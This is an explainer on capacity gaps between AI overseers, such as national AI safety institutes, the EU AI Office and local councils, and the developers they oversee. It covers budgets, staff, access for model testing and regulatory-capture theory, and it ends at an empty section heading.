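# Capacity gaps between AI overseers and AI developers

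## What is a capacity gap between an overseer and an AI developer?

A capacity gap is the difference in staff, money and technical expertise between a body that oversees AI developers and the developers themselves. Overseers range from town councils to the European Commission, and most are far smaller than the leading developers. The gap is extreme in the United States, where the federal government allocates about $10 million a year to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, raised about $81 billion in a record initial public offering, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

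Anthropic therefore raised roughly 8,100 times CAISSI's yearly allocation in one offering. That ratio proves little by itself, because it compares a yearly budget with a one-off sale of shares. It jumped on the day of the sale, although CAISSI's ability to test models had not declined. Testing also costs much less than building. Developers spend most of their money on making their systems more powerful, and the columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, described their investment in safety roles as "a rounding error" by comparison. CAISSI's British counterpart has about eight times the budget, which buys a great deal more testing, but it would still face a ratio of about 1,000 to one and so look nearly as hopeless.

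It is more useful to compare what the overseer and the developer each bring to a single piece of work, such as a model test, an investigation, a permit hearing or the drafting of a standard.

### Staff, legal budget and expertise

The staff gap is the difference in how many people each side can put on the same piece of work. The legal budget gap is the difference in what each can spend on lawyers, expert witnesses and appeals. The expertise gap concerns whether anyone on the overseer's side knows enough to judge the company's claims about its model.

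Overseers often have staff who lack the technical expertise to assess AI systems. Many of the national authorities that will supervise AI systems under the European Union's AI Act have long experience of regulation, but *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) found that, depending on the country, they have "limited to no technical expertise in AI assessment". Such an authority may have many good lawyers and product inspectors but be unable to tell whether a company's robustness test was sound. For the United States, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a 2025 source that warned of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" and attributed it partly to uncompetitive pay.

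A capacity gap is between one overseer and one company, so the same overseer can have a small gap with a start-up and an enormous one with Google. The gap can also favour the overseer. Some firms under the AI Act know how to build a system but lack the people to assess it beyond its immediate performance, so a modestly staffed authority could have the greater capacity.

An overseer does not have to match a company's capacity to do its job, so a small one may do enough. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which deals with human control over AI systems that carry out AI research, uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it actually gets. Oversight capacity, meaning expertise plus resources, is one of the things that affect this gap. An organisation can have the capacity and not use it, because checking costs money or because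 somebody was negligent. This is also true of public bodies, so even a well-funded overseer may do nothing.

### Capacity, power and access

Capacity is distinct from legal power and from access, though people often confuse them. Legal power is the authority to compel a company to, for example, hand over documents, open its premises, withdraw a product or pay a fine. The AI Act and the EU's older product-safety rules grant a good deal of this power. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), national authorities can demand full access to documentation and datasets, obtain source code under certain conditions, inspect premises without notice and order a system off the market. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has similar powers over the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots.

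Access is what an overseer may see or use, and for how long. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. Access to the model ranges from "black-box" (the tester types questions and reads answers) through "grey-box" (the tester also sees some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word) to "white-box" (the tester can examine all of the model's internal workings and retrain it). Information about the model includes its training data, how the company deploys it, the company's own test results and its safeguards.

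A regulator's legal powers do not always give it access to the information it needs. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem with models that a company uses only internally. To establish that a law covers such a model, a regulator needs to know how much computing power went into it and what it can do, but the regulator may have no authority to demand those facts until it has established that the law applies. A New York law partly remedies this by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years, so the state at least knows which developers to ask.

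Conversely, an overseer can get access without the power to demand it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that the agency gained the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model whose hacking abilities had raised concern, only after Brussels had negotiated for it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the delay at three months.

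*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) provides two older examples for the grid below. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates whether a convicted person will reoffend, and some American judges consult it at sentencing. It is a fairly simple statistical model that predicts only marginally better than untrained volunteers. Anyone with statistical training could check how it produces its estimates, but trade-secret protection prevents them from doing so. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI-based medical devices before sale and can recall them afterwards. Its reviewers can still assess most of the 1,250 or more devices it had authorised by early 2025. Most of those devices do one narrow job, and none used generative AI.

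| Situation | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Power without capacity | An AI Act authority with no technical staff | It can demand a dataset that nobody in the building can interpret |
| Capacity without power | The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | It can find a danger but cannot order the developer to fix it |
| Power and capacity without access | A court faced with COMPAS | It can restrict the tool but cannot check how it works |
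| All three | The FDA, for narrow medical AI | Little so far; generative AI devices would be a harder test |

Real institutions fit these rows only roughly. The court in the COMPAS case, for instance, had no statisticians of its own but could easily have found some.

### Who the overseers are

Local governments decide whether a data centre may go up on a particular site and on what conditions, and they buy AI tools for their schools, police forces and offices. A council can refuse a permit or decline a contract, within the limits of state or national law, but it has no authority over how anyone trains a model.

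National AI safety institutes, such as CAISSI and UK AISI, test advanced models and report what they find, usually by agreement with the developer. They cannot compel a company to submit a model or to act on the results. ABC News contrasts CAISSI with the federal car-safety regulator, which crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. CAISSI also has a weak legal basis. A bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

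Statutory enforcers have compulsory powers, and they decide whether a company has broken the law and what it must do about it. The FDA does much of this work before a product goes on sale. The AI Act's enforcers mostly act after sale, because the Act doesn't require regulatory approval beforehand. Most companies judge for themselves which risk category their system falls into and whether it complies. The category can be hard to determine. *Regulating AI Agents* cites an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40 per cent did not fit conclusively into any of the Act's categories.

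Standards bodies write the technical detail that legislators leave out. For the AI Act, the main one is JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. It cannot compel anyone, but its decisions matter because a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, and because the Commission may substitute its own specifications only if the committee fails to deliver.

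Outside auditors and evaluators are private organisations, some of them non-profits, that examine a developer's models or safety practices and give an opinion. METR and Apollo Research, for example, test models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Outside auditors and evaluators have no power to compel developers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that what they see "remains dependent on developer discretion". In practice, they often get only black-box access, which lets them question a model but not inspect its internals.

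### Measuring capacity

No single number captures all this. Five measures are practical, and each goes wrong in its own way.

The most natural measure of the gap is the number of technical staff per company overseen. The EU AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, and 24 developers have signed the code of practice that spells out their duties under the EU AI Act. That is about five staff per signatory, but this ratio overstates the number of technical staff per company. The 125 include economists, lawyers and operations staff, and they are spread across six units, one of which works on "AI for Societal Good". *Regulating AI Agents* places enforcement of the rules on AI agents in only two of the six. The 24 also exclude Meta, which refused to sign the code but is still subject to the Act. However, a headcount can understate capacity because it leaves out outside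 experts, such as the scientific panel that may alert the Office to risks.

Budget per investigation measures the legal side of the gap more closely, but it is distorted by how many cases the overseer chooses to open. An agency with $10 million a year can spend $500,000 on each of twenty cases or $5 million on each of two. With two cases it looks ten times better equipped, though it may have opened so few because it was afraid to open more. The figure also means little without the company's spending on the same case, which companies rarely publish.

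Pay relative to industry helps predict whether an overseer can hire and keep specialists, but it doesn't capture the other obstacles. *Regulating AI Agents* judges the AI Office's salaries uncompetitive, but also cites slow recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance staff among the member states, all of which have delayed appointments, including to leadership posts. Higher pay would not fix those problems, nor would it have helped CAISSI in April 2026, when its new director was fired within days.

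The number of days of model access is a measure of access, but it determines how much use an overseer can make of its staff. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Their case for longer access depends on the assumption that staffing stays constant, so that more days mean more expert hours. That assumption is doubtful where there is a capacity gap, since twenty days are of little use to an authority whose only evaluator is busy with another model. The number of days also doesn't reflect the depth of access. An evaluator might well learn more from a week of white-box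 access with the company's own test results than from a month of typing in questions.

The share of committee seats is a measure that applies to standards bodies. JTC 21 draws its members largely from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but few do, often because they lack the money or do not know that they can. Seats are easy to count but are a poor guide to influence. More than a thousand participants from industry, academia and civil society contributed to the EU's code of practice, and independent experts chaired the work, so a count of participants would have suggested balanced representation. But the Act gives developers the leading role in drafting such codes, and towards the end critics complained that several large American companies had privileged access to the process.

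Combining the measures into an index does not remove these faults. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) says of the OECD's index of national AI policy that indicators are necessary but do not give a full picture of how well a country governs.

### Would an equal overseer have decided differently?

A capacity gap, however large, matters only if it changes a decision. One can test this by imagining an overseer that has the same legal powers and access and answers to the same political leaders, but whose staff, legal budget and expertise match what the company brought to the matter. If that overseer would have made the same decision, something other than the gap caused it.

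By this test, COMPAS is not an example of a capacity gap. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the program, but only with written warnings and never as the deciding factor in a sentence. The court could not verify the program's method, and it would have faced the same trade-secret claim even with ten statisticians on its staff. The obstacle was the legal limit on access. Capacity would decide the result if an AI Act authority obtained a company's test data but missed a flaw because nobody there could interpret the data.

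Other cases are less clear. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. More money might have helped CAISSI resume publishing if it stopped because of departures and the lack of a permanent leader, but not if it stopped because of the White House's involvement. A bigger technical staff would have shortened the EU's three-month wait for Mythos 5 only if Anthropic had been choosing its testers by their skill.

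The test has to cover decisions the overseer never made. A short-staffed overseer may do its visible work well but never open difficult investigations, and a study of its published rulings would not reveal this.

It also rests on a comparison that nobody can observe directly. Comparing different institutions is a weak substitute, as Rost concedes about his own study of six governance arrangements. The arrangements that face the most capable AI systems also tend to have the weakest institutional design, and six cases are too few to tell which of the two causes the trouble. Better evidence comes from comparing a single overseer before and after its funding changed, or several overseers that apply the same law with different resources. The AI Act should eventually make the second comparison possible, since national authorities with very unequal expertise will enforce the same rules on high-risk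 systems. However, the EU has postponed those rules, largely because the standards were late.

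## How does a capacity gap let a developer shape the outcome?

A capacity gap can help a developer in five ways. The overseer may inspect too rarely to deter violations. It may avoid lawsuits it has a fair chance of winning. It may depend on the company for facts it cannot check, or receive more material than its staff can read. It may come to share the industry's outlook, because it recruits from the industry and learns from it. Economists and legal scholars described these problems long before anyone regulated AI, and most of the evidence comes from pollution control, finance and the courts.

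### Too few inspections

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*. What a government spends on police and courts helps determine how likely it is to discover an offence and convict the offender. The government also chooses the size and form of the punishment. For a company that cares only about money, this leads to a simple condition. A rule deters the company when

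*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that the overseer catches the company and makes it pay, *F* is the fine, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by skipping a required safety test, and the fine is $100 million. The developer has a financial reason to skip the test only if the overseer catches fewer than 10% of violations. If the overseer catches 8%, the expected fine is $8 million, so skipping the test earns the developer $2 million on average. If the overseer catches 12%, the expected fine is $12 million, and skipping the test loses $2 million on average.

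More inspectors therefore help a great deal in some situations and hardly at all in others. If detection rises in proportion to inspections, an overseer needs about 50% more inspections to raise its detection rate from 8% to 12%, and doing so completely changes the developer's behaviour. Raising the rate from 2% to 6% takes three times as many inspections and changes nothing, because the expected fine is still below the developer's gain. The effect would be smoother across a whole industry, since some companies gain more from a violation than others.

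The probability *p* also depends on the overseer's lawyers and technical experts. An overseer that discovers 20% of violations and proves 60% of those has a *p* of 12%. If its lawyers are outmatched, or its engineers cannot defend their test results, it may prove only 40%, and *p* falls to 8%. A developer can therefore lower *p* by contesting the evidence well, even if it hides nothing.

Another, cheaper remedy in Becker's framework is to raise the fine. At a detection rate of 8%, any fine above $125 million would deter the developer without new inspectors. This is a serious argument against spending more on staff, but statutes usually cap fines, and a start-up cannot pay more than it owns. A company that faces a larger fine will also spend more on fighting it, which lowers *p*.

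### The cost of going to court

A court case costs money whoever wins, and some parties can afford it far more easily than others. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, distinguished "one-shotters", such as divorcing spouses, who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", such as insurance companies, which fight many similar cases and have little at stake in any one of them. Galanter listed nine advantages of repeat players. For example, they write the contract, have specialists at hand, know the court's officials, and have a reputation for toughness to protect. They can also accept a bad loss in one case to get a better average over many, whereas a one-shotter with a great deal at stake tends to choose whatever avoids the worst result.

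The most important advantage for oversight is that a repeat player can "play for rules" by settling cases that might set a bad precedent and fighting those that might set a good one. Galanter cited research on American car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under a law requiring good faith. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide all its later dealings. It settled when the facts favoured the dealer and went to court when they did not. Individual dealers mostly wanted money and accepted the settlements, so the courts heard a series of cases that suited the manufacturers.

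The same reasoning applies to a town that has refused a permit and now faces a lawsuit. Suppose winning is worth $5 million to the town and it has a 30% chance of winning. If it loses, it pays $1 million in damages. Its defence costs $1 million, or half that if it can share the cost with other towns. Settling counts as zero.

| Value to the town, in $ million | Pays for its own defence | Shares the cost |
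|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of winning 5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 70% chance of paying 1 in damages | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Cost of the defence | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Net value of fighting | −0.2 | +0.3 |

Saline Township in Michigan settled when a data-centre developer sued it, as a town paying its legal costs alone should. Sharing those costs would make the suit worth fighting, even though the town's legal case would be no stronger.

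Cheaper lawyers would not change every decision, however. With these stakes, a town that pays for its own defence should fight only if its chance of winning is above 33%. Sharing the cost lowers that threshold to 25%, and a free defence would lower it to about 17%. A town with a 10% chance should settle even if its defence is free, because its legal case is too weak. The calculation also assumes that the town can afford to lose. A township with a yearly budget of $1 million might sensibly settle even when fighting has a positive expected value, because it has a 70% chance of owing $1.5 million.

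Galanter's argument applies less to government bodies that litigate often, and he himself classed regulatory agencies as repeat players. When he wrote, the US government appealed to the Supreme Court in a tenth of the cases it could have appealed, while its opponents appealed in nearly half of theirs, and the government won about 70% of the appeals it brought. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (Farole, 1999) summarises later research on the courts, which found that governments generally win more often than businesses, and businesses more often than individuals. The cost of litigation is therefore a weaker explanation for the failures of a national regulator than for those of a small town. Galanter even counted disputes between property developers and suburbs as disputes between repeat players. But he thought of repeat players and one-shotters as ends of a scale, and a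 rural township dealing with its first data centre is much closer to the one-shotter end than a suburb that argues about zoning every year. A newly created AI overseer is somewhere in between, since it may have good lawyers but no past cases of its own.

*A Classic at 25*, a later reassessment of Galanter's article, argues that success in court explains relatively little of why the powerful do well in general. Much of a company's influence on its overseer comes before anyone files a lawsuit, while the overseer is still trying to establish the facts.

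### What only the company knows

A company almost always knows more about its own business than its regulator does. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built the best-known model of this problem in the 1980s and set it out in full in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993). In their model, the regulator can read the firm's accounts at the end of the year but does not know how cheaply the firm could have done the work or how hard it tried to keep costs down.

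Suppose a city hires a firm to run its waterworks for a year. An efficient firm has costs of $8 million and an inefficient one has costs of $10 million, and the city thinks the two are equally likely. Either firm can cut its costs by $2 million with extra effort, which its managers would pay $1 million to avoid. If the city could tell which type the firm was, it would offer an efficient firm a fixed price of $7 million and an inefficient one $9 million, so its average bill would be $8 million.

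If the city has to ask the firm which type it is, an efficient firm will claim to be inefficient. It collects $9 million, spends the equivalent of $7 million and keeps $2 million, which economists call an information rent. The city's average bill rises to $9 million.

Laffont and Tirole's solution is for the city to let the firm choose between a fixed price of just over $7 million and full reimbursement of whatever costs appear in the accounts. The efficient firm takes the fixed price, because it makes a small profit on it and none on reimbursement. The inefficient firm takes reimbursement, has no reason to economise, and costs the city $10 million. The average bill is now about $8.5 million. Offering the choice recovers half of what the city lost through ignorance, and an engineer who could tell the two types apart would save the city another $0.5 million a year on average.

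AI overseers rarely set prices, so the advantage a developer gains from knowing more is usually leniency. A developer that says a safeguard would take a year to build may get a later deadline or a weaker requirement if nobody at the overseer can judge the claim. The city can read the accounts afterwards, but an AI Act authority without technical staff may never learn whether the developer's claim was true.

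*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) adapts this kind of model to AI. The regulator has only black-box access and has to judge an AI model from a limited sample of its behaviour. Each company pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on the test results. The rule works if companies that comply can expect to earn back the fee and violators cannot.

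The overseer's testing budget can affect which companies enter the market. Suppose, for illustration, that the fee is $10 million and the licence is worth $30 million to a company whose model passes. If a non-compliant model has a 25% chance of passing by luck, its owner expects to earn $7.5 million, which is less than the fee, and stays out. The owner of a compliant model that passes 90% of the time expects to earn $27 million and enters. Now suppose the rule and the fee stay the same, but the overseer can afford only a shorter test, which the non-compliant model passes 40% of the time. Its owner then expects to earn $12 million and enters too.

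Singh and colleagues also prove a limit that no testing budget can remove. A regulator can keep out every non-compliant company and admit every compliant one only if any random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant (mathematically, the set of non-compliant results must be closed and convex). Many sensible rules fail this condition. One example is a rule that a model must be at least 75% accurate for both men and women. A model that is 95% accurate for men and 60% for women fails, as does a model with the reverse scores. But a company that sends each query to one of the two at random would score 77.5% for both groups and pass, though it has improved neither model. The regulator could refuse any result that such a mixture might produce, but it would then turn away an honest company whose single model scores 77.5% for both groups. An overseer without a statistician might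 never notice the loophole, but even with a hundred statisticians it would have to rewrite the rule or accept one of the two errors.

### More information than the overseer can read

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how companies can gain control of an overseer's decision by supplying too much information, rather than by keeping it secret. The paper is about the rules that American agencies issue under powers from Congress. An agency has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider everything it receives, or risk losing in court. Appeal courts limit the length of lawyers' briefs, but agencies set no such limit on comments, so a company has little reason to leave out a technical point.

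Letters, meetings, studies and petitions accumulate, and each one takes up agency staff time. Groups with little money, such as environmental charities, can no longer keep up and drop out. They also struggle to raise donations for a dispute about the details of a valve. The agency then faces a single well-informed side, which can sue if the agency ignores its points. Officials concede some of these points, often just to finish a binding rule. Wagner stresses that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist industry pressure, and even when the companies don't intend to swamp anyone.

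In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) looked for this pattern in 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. Before publishing a proposal, the agency recorded an average of 84 informal contacts per rule with industry, 9 with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry then sent 81% of the formal comments, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. Of the significant changes the agency made in response to comments, 83% weakened the rule, and rules that drew more industry comments had more of these changes.

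Some companies start even earlier. One corporate official described spending about nine months on a draft regulation, with 300 pages of text and technical data, and giving it to the EPA before the agency had really begun its own work. The official said it had "a tremendous impact".

The count of contacts is stronger evidence than the figures on weakened rules, which depend on law students' judgements of what each change did. The students agreed poorly with one another on some categories and could not distinguish large changes from small ones. The EPA may also have proposed stricter rules than it expected to keep, to leave room for concessions. The agency's shortage of staff was only part of the problem. An EPA with twice as many engineers could have read everything, but it would still have heard almost entirely from one side and faced most of its lawsuits from that side.

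How an agency organises its consultations also matters. In *Deliberative Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2021) followed 125 rules at three American agencies. All three talked extensively with interested parties before and after the formal comment period. The researchers judged this process problematic at the EPA and the workplace safety agency, for roughly opposite reasons, but more promising at the Federal Communications Commission.

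AI rules are technical and the companies hold most of the relevant facts, which are conditions Wagner considers dangerous. However, Wagner says that information capture mainly affects obscure rules. When a rule is in the news, opposing groups find the money to take part and have good reason to make their arguments short and clear. The EU's code of practice drew wide participation, and its critics complained about privileged access rather than the volume of documents. The technical standards that support the AI Act get far less public attention and are probably more exposed to information capture.

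### Staff and ideas from the industry

An overseer that cannot train its own specialists has to hire them from elsewhere, most obviously from the industry it oversees. Many of its staff will also expect to work in that industry later. The usual worry about this "revolving door" is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them.

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that officials can come to favour an industry even when they aren't hoping for a job in it, because they trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people in their social circle. Kwak bases these psychological claims on laboratory experiments. In one, participants made more generous offers to people labelled "stars", supposedly on the basis of a trivia quiz but in effect at random.

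Kwak then applies this to American bank regulators before the financial crisis that began in 2007. In one story, the team setting up a new consumer protection agency in 2010 visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. The person worked for the regulator that already supervised the institution and kept staff there.

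Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. Cultural capture can also happen without a capacity gap, since a regulator with thousands of staff can absorb the industry's views as easily as one with ten. But a gap makes it more likely, because officials who cannot test a company's claims have to decide whom to trust.

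The revolving door is easier to study, but the results conflict. Kwak cites a count of 148 former employees of financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. The count shows how common the move is, but not how those people behaved as regulators. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that these patents seemed to be of lower quality.

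In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively while at the agency, although there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington. The likely reason for the tougher enforcement is that law firms want to hire people who have shown they can win. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more bank regulators left for the private sector in periods of intense enforcement, which also suggests that employers were paying for expertise rather than returning favours.

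These findings are compatible if the effect of industry job prospects depends on what a future employer wants and can see. A securities lawyer builds a reputation by winning difficult cases in public, while a patent examiner can do a firm a favour that hardly anyone else will notice. By this reasoning, a government tester has little reason to hold back, because finding a dangerous flaw in a model demonstrates a skill that every developer wants. An official who quietly decides whether to open an investigation into one company is in a position more like the patent examiner's. A blanket ban on industry jobs would treat the tester and the official alike, and would make it harder for an overseer that already pays badly to recruit.

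### When is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture, in which an overseer's decisions steadily shift towards the industry's interest, can happen without a capacity gap. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek and obtain regulation for their own benefit. An industry can use the state's power to keep out competitors, hold up prices or get subsidies, and it gives politicians votes and money in return. For example, a licensing board may keep newcomers out of a trade even though it has plenty of staff and knows the trade very well.

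The two problems call for different remedies. If large developers persuaded a legislature to adopt licensing rules that only they could afford to meet, a bigger and more expert overseer would make matters worse by enforcing those rules more effectively. Adding staff helps only where the overseer is trying to serve the public but lacks the means.

Laffont and Tirole connected the problems of ignorance and corruption in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a legislature relies on an agency that may learn the firm's true costs and may keep quiet about them. In the waterworks example, an efficient firm that can pass as inefficient gains $2 million, so it would pay an official up to that amount for silence. Hiring a better engineer would not help if the firm could then bribe the engineer. But when the city offers the choice of contracts, the firm earns almost nothing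 from its secret and has little reason to bribe anyone. A rule that reduces what a firm can gain from private information therefore protects an overseer against corruption as well as ignorance.

Some scholars think people allege capture far too readily. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which includes Kwak's essay, want anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about.

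Few cases meet that standard. Kwak admits that the deregulation of American finance doesn't clearly meet it, despite the crisis that followed. In the 1990s, a customer sued Citibank over late fees on a credit card. During the case, the bank's federal regulator issued a regulation that supported the bank, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulation. This looks like capture, but a single national rule on fees arguably made credit cheaper. The study of air pollution rules shows what industry did and that the rules moved in its direction. It doesn't show that the public was worse off, because some changes may have corrected the agency's mistakes.

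Industry does correct mistakes, and regulators often want its help. One EPA official said the agency brought companies in early because it would otherwise consult textbooks and write "ridiculous" rules, since "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". The EPA asked for much of what it received. Besides the 84 informal contacts with industry before each proposal, it had a similar number of written exchanges arising from formal requests for information. An AI overseer needs this kind of help at least as much, since the developer's test results and training records are often the best evidence about a model. Whether the help improves a rule depends largely on whether the overseer has someone who can check it.

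## How do national AI safety institutes compare with the companies they test?

CAISI and UK AISI, the two best-known national AI safety institutes, do similar work, but UK AISI has far more money. Comparing them gives some idea of how a bigger budget can help an overseer that cannot compel companies to cooperate.

### Budgets, staff and pay

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include a loan. ABC News reported the regular allocation of $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger centre, puts the operating budget for the 2026 fiscal year at $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan that covered two years, from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. The loan period ended with the fiscal year on 30 September, so $10 million is probably the better current figure.

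The comparisons with Britain also roughly agree, although they start from different figures for CAISI's budget. If CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the British budget, UK AISI has about $80 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times the $15 million figure, or slightly under $90 million. Britain has since promised its institute another £120 million (about $161 million), according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over five years, that would add about $32 million a year, roughly three times CAISI's $10 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending.

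| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | About $80–90 million, before the new £120 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | Over 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Pay for specialists | Up to $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale, more by special authority | Up to about £145,000 in 2025 |
| Legal basis | A decision by the Commerce Secretary | A research body inside government, without regulatory powers |

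IFP estimates that a technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing or outside contracts. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives the centre seventeen tasks, so a staff of 28 would have fewer than two people for each.

Pay explains little of the difference between the two institutes, because their top salaries are similar. UK AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered its most senior researchers about £145,000, including an allowance for technical skills, which is roughly the top of the ordinary American scale. Both are low for the industry. IFP says CAISI would have to exceed the ordinary limit to attract senior researchers and team leaders, and that its parent agency has the authority to do so. Hiring rules also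 restrict recruitment. A NIST notice for a research scientist job at CAISI required American citizenship and said reviewers would ignore anything after the second page of a résumé.

CAISI has nevertheless hired some very good people. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions, and Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. Its main weaknesses are its small staff and its legal position. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the former AI Safety Institute as a centre for standards and innovation in June 2025, and no statute sets out its duties. A later secretary could presumably reorganise it as easily.

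Most other national institutes are small or new. Canada launched one in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, which is less per year than CAISSI gets. Japan placed its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, South Korea placed its own inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and Singapore gave the role to a centre at Nanyang Technological University, so each can draw on a larger technical organisation. India announced a network of universities and research bodies in January 2025, and Australia announced an institute that November. South Korea's institute has a firmer legal basis than CAISSI because the AI Basic Act provides for it.

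### How a voluntary test works

The developer decides whether a test happens. A company that has not signed an agreement with the American centre has no obligation to it, however dangerous the company's model may be. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, and MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

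The developer also supplies the model, so it controls which version the testers see. NIST says that developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These are useful because a public model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to, and a version without safeguards will show whether it can. But this kind of test doesn't show how well the safeguards work, so the institute needs the finished product as well. If the developer supplies only the finished product, the testers have to defeat its safeguards before they can measure what the model can do. That takes expert time, which CAISI has little of.

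The developer largely sets the timetable too. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites companies to give the government access up to 30 days before wider release, while an earlier draft reportedly proposed 90, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate. The order's 30 calendar days contain about 21 working days, but they are a maximum, so a developer that offers only a week still meets its terms. Charnock and colleagues' warning about short tests applies more strongly to a centre this small, because its few specialists may be busy with another of its five partners.

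After the test, the developer decides what to fix. NIST describes one aim of the agreements as "voluntary product improvements".

The right to publish is less clear, and both government officials and developers have a say. Under the June order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency are to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers choose what to report in system cards, the documents they issue with new models, so some of what the public knows about government testing comes from the companies tested.

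None of these limits applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. CAISI didn't need an agreement with the company to test it, and the 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, about three weeks after the release. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and roughly as capable overall as an OpenAI model from six months earlier.

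### CAISSI in 2026

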